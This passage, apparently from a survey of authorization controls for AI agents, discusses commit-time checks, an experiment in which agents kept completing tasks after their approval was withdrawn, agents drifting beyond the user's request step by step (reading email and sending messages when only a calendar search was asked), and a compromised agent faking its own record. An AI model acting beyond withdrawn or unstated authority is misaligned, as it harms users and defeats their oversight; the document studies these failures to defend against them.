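Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They show that the checker always selects one complete justification, that every change made through the protected service had a valid justification at the moment it was made, and that a reservation works only once and only for its exact action. The proofs assume that every change goes through the protected service, that the check and the write happen as one step, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. The guarantee against mixing old and new approvals also assumes that the services issue accurate evidence and never reuse an identifier.

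Some of the proofs show what happens when an assumption fails. For example, if the policy is incomplete, the protected service can make a forbidden change even though its check and write are atomic. The proofs don't show that the Python programs match the mathematical model or that they recover correctly from a crash. The two prototypes for separate services don't meet the assumption about honest evidence, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to them.

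### Whether agents notice a change themselves

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop when they lose authority, using 18 tasks and five models. The instructions allowed each agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun preparing or making the change, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on.

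In some runs the agent got no signal that anything had changed. In others it received a factual notice or had a tool to check the status. Each model had 36 runs of each kind without a protected service to stop it. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool only | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
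| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The no-signal results partly reflect the test's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have found out about the change, but any completed task still counted as unauthorised. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the relevant information with its ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9, and these figures are a fairer measure of how often the models failed to check.

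The notice helped every model a lot. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it prepared and made the change in the same turn, before a notice could reach it. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol almost as much as a notice because that model nearly always used the tool, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually didn't.

Claude Fable 5's figures are harder to interpret because its remaining runs are not a representative sample. Anthropic's interface blocked 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. It blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others.

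These results suggest that a scheduler should tell the agent when a job's permissions change. But the notice can arrive too late, and the user might withdraw approval after the agent last checks, so the payment service still needs its own check. The study used synthetic tasks and made each change during a run. An agent that starts a job two weeks after the user's consent may have even less reason to suspect a change.

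An agent can sometimes continue a job after a refusal. In a separate test, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after losing permission to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models made 12 attempts without a check on the approval, and all 12 succeeded. With the check, none succeeded, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test site instead. It had separate permission to publish there, and its instructions named the test site as the fallback. The invoice job could also have a fallback, such as preparing the payment and leaving it for the user to review.

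### When the agent or the task has changed

By 15 June, the agent may be different from the one the user set up. The company may have switched to a new model, or the agent may have saved notes from earlier runs. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that a grant can go out of date this way even when its wording and the agent's tools stay the same.

They suggest that the user set two limits at the start. One is a list of changes that the grant can survive, which they call the transition envelope. If any other change occurs, the system suspends the grant before the next protected action, however small that action is. The other limit is a fixed ceiling, $B$, on what the agent may ever do under the grant. Within it, the agent's active permissions can grow or shrink. If the system proposes permissions $P^{\text{prop}}_t$ at time $t$, the agent gets

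$$P_t = P^{\text{prop}}_t \cap B,$$

which means that it gets only the part that is also under the ceiling.

The invoice job might start with a limit of 200 euros per payment, which rises to 500 after ten correct payments, but only the user could allow 600. Zhang and Zhang point out that if the agent can produce the evidence of its own good record, a compromised agent could fake it, so the user's real protection is the 500-euro ceiling.

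Their list of relevant changes includes new models, memories, tools and helper agents, weaker approval settings, and a move to a new phase of the task, such as from drafting a message to sending it. A grant that required everything to stay the same would be suspended by any new note in the agent's memory, while a grant that depended only on the list of tools would stay in force even if a memory changed how the agent used them.

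Memory is a particular problem for the invoice job. Suppose the stranger's email arrives before the run on 8 June, and the agent saves a note that the supplier has a new account. On 15 June, the agent reads the note and may no longer have the email. A rule that suspended the job after every new note would catch this but make the agent's memory nearly useless. A better rule might let the agent keep notes but forbid it to take an account number from them. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often changes like these cause harm, or how often their method would interrupt harmless jobs.

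Helper agents can also keep running after the parent agent that started them stops. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol in which a helper's authority expires within a fixed time after its parent stops running. For the invoice job, this would keep a helper from paying bills long after the user shut down the parent.

The user's purpose is even harder to track. If the user hires an accountant on 10 June to pay all the bills but forgets to cancel the agent's payment job for 15 June, the grant is still in force that day, and the agent may pay an invoice that the accountant has already paid. The system could prevent the double payment by checking that each invoice is unpaid, if the accountant's payments appear in a record it can read. But it can't detect a change of mind that nobody has recorded.

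An agent might also pay an invoice twice on its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that sends a purchase request, gets no reply and tries again, although the first purchase went through. Ordinary software prevents this by giving both attempts the same identifier. But an agent may change its plan after an apparent failure, for instance by splitting a 420-euro payment into two of 210, and the new requests then look unrelated to the old one. Recording how much of each invoice the agent has paid, or may have paid, would be safer than recording the requests.

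Zhou and Zhang also point out that withdrawing permission does less as an action progresses. It can stop a payment that the agent hasn't sent. Once the bank has the request, stopping the payment depends on the bank. If the agent has sent someone confidential information, withdrawing its access won't get the information back.

### When each step is allowed but the whole job isn't

A run can also move away from the user's request one step at a time. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this authorization drift in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times in a calendar without reading email or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the user's email for background, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. The user's accounts allow all of these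 actions, but the user asked only for the calendar search.

The RAC checker starts with a grant that says which actions, resources and purposes the task allows. Each accepted step passes on the same permissions or narrower ones. RAC checks every new step against the permissions passed on by earlier steps, and a blocked step can't be used to justify a later one. In the calendar example, RAC blocks the email search, so the assistant never reaches the step of sending the message.

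RAC blocked all 1,008 forbidden cases in a purpose-built test, while the best simpler checker missed 509. The researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules that RAC enforces, so this result mainly shows that the program follows its specification. A more demanding test used plans written by a language model with no information about RAC. In that test, RAC caught 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached, or 93%, compared with 69% for the best simpler checker. Neither checker blocked any permitted steps in the part of the test that the researchers scored.

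The prototype would probably have trouble with the invoice job, because it rejects any step that combines results from several earlier steps. Paying an invoice may require an amount from an email and an account number from a supplier list, and the agent would normally read these in separate steps. The researchers leave such combinations to future work.

### Rechecking a rule that was too broad

One objection to all these methods is that they only confirm what the user originally allowed. If the original rule was too broad, checking it again will produce the same wrong answer.

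This is correct for the invoice job as the user wrote it. By 15 June, none of the facts the rule depends on have changed, so even a perfect check at the moment of payment would approve the theft. The researchers accept this limit. RAC assumes the grant already reflects what the user wants, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover facts the policy leaves out. In Zhang and Zhang's system, the user can also set the ceiling too high.

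Commit-time authorization makes one kind of vagueness easier to notice. A standing rule can justify a payment only if its recorded scope covers every input to that payment, including the account number, so someone has to decide whether the job may pay any account or only those on a list. If that person chooses "any account", the theft would still go through, but the rule would record the choice, whereas on 1 June the user never considered it.

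If the rule lists the accounts, the theft fails, as it did with the narrower payment capability. Checking the rule at the moment of payment also means that a user who removes an account on Sunday can be sure Monday's run won't pay it. The system also has to pass the restriction to the service that makes the payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the system turns this into a general permission to send email. The mail service checks that permission correctly and still lets the agent send the summary to someone else.

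The next table shows what a check just before the payment could do in several versions of the invoice job.

| What happened before the payment | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| The user cancelled the job | Yes |
| The user removed the supplier from the list | Yes, if the payment service reads the current list |
| Someone else paid the invoice | Only if the rule requires the invoice to be unpaid |
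| A stranger's email gave a new account number | Only if the rule limits which accounts the agent can pay |
| The email led the agent to change the supplier list | Only if a change to the list needs someone else's approval |
| The user forgot about a job they no longer wanted | No |

Requiring users to renew the job every few months, as AP2's short expiry dates might, would limit the damage from a forgotten job. The renewal screen could also list the accounts the agent had paid, so the user might notice any they didn't recognise.
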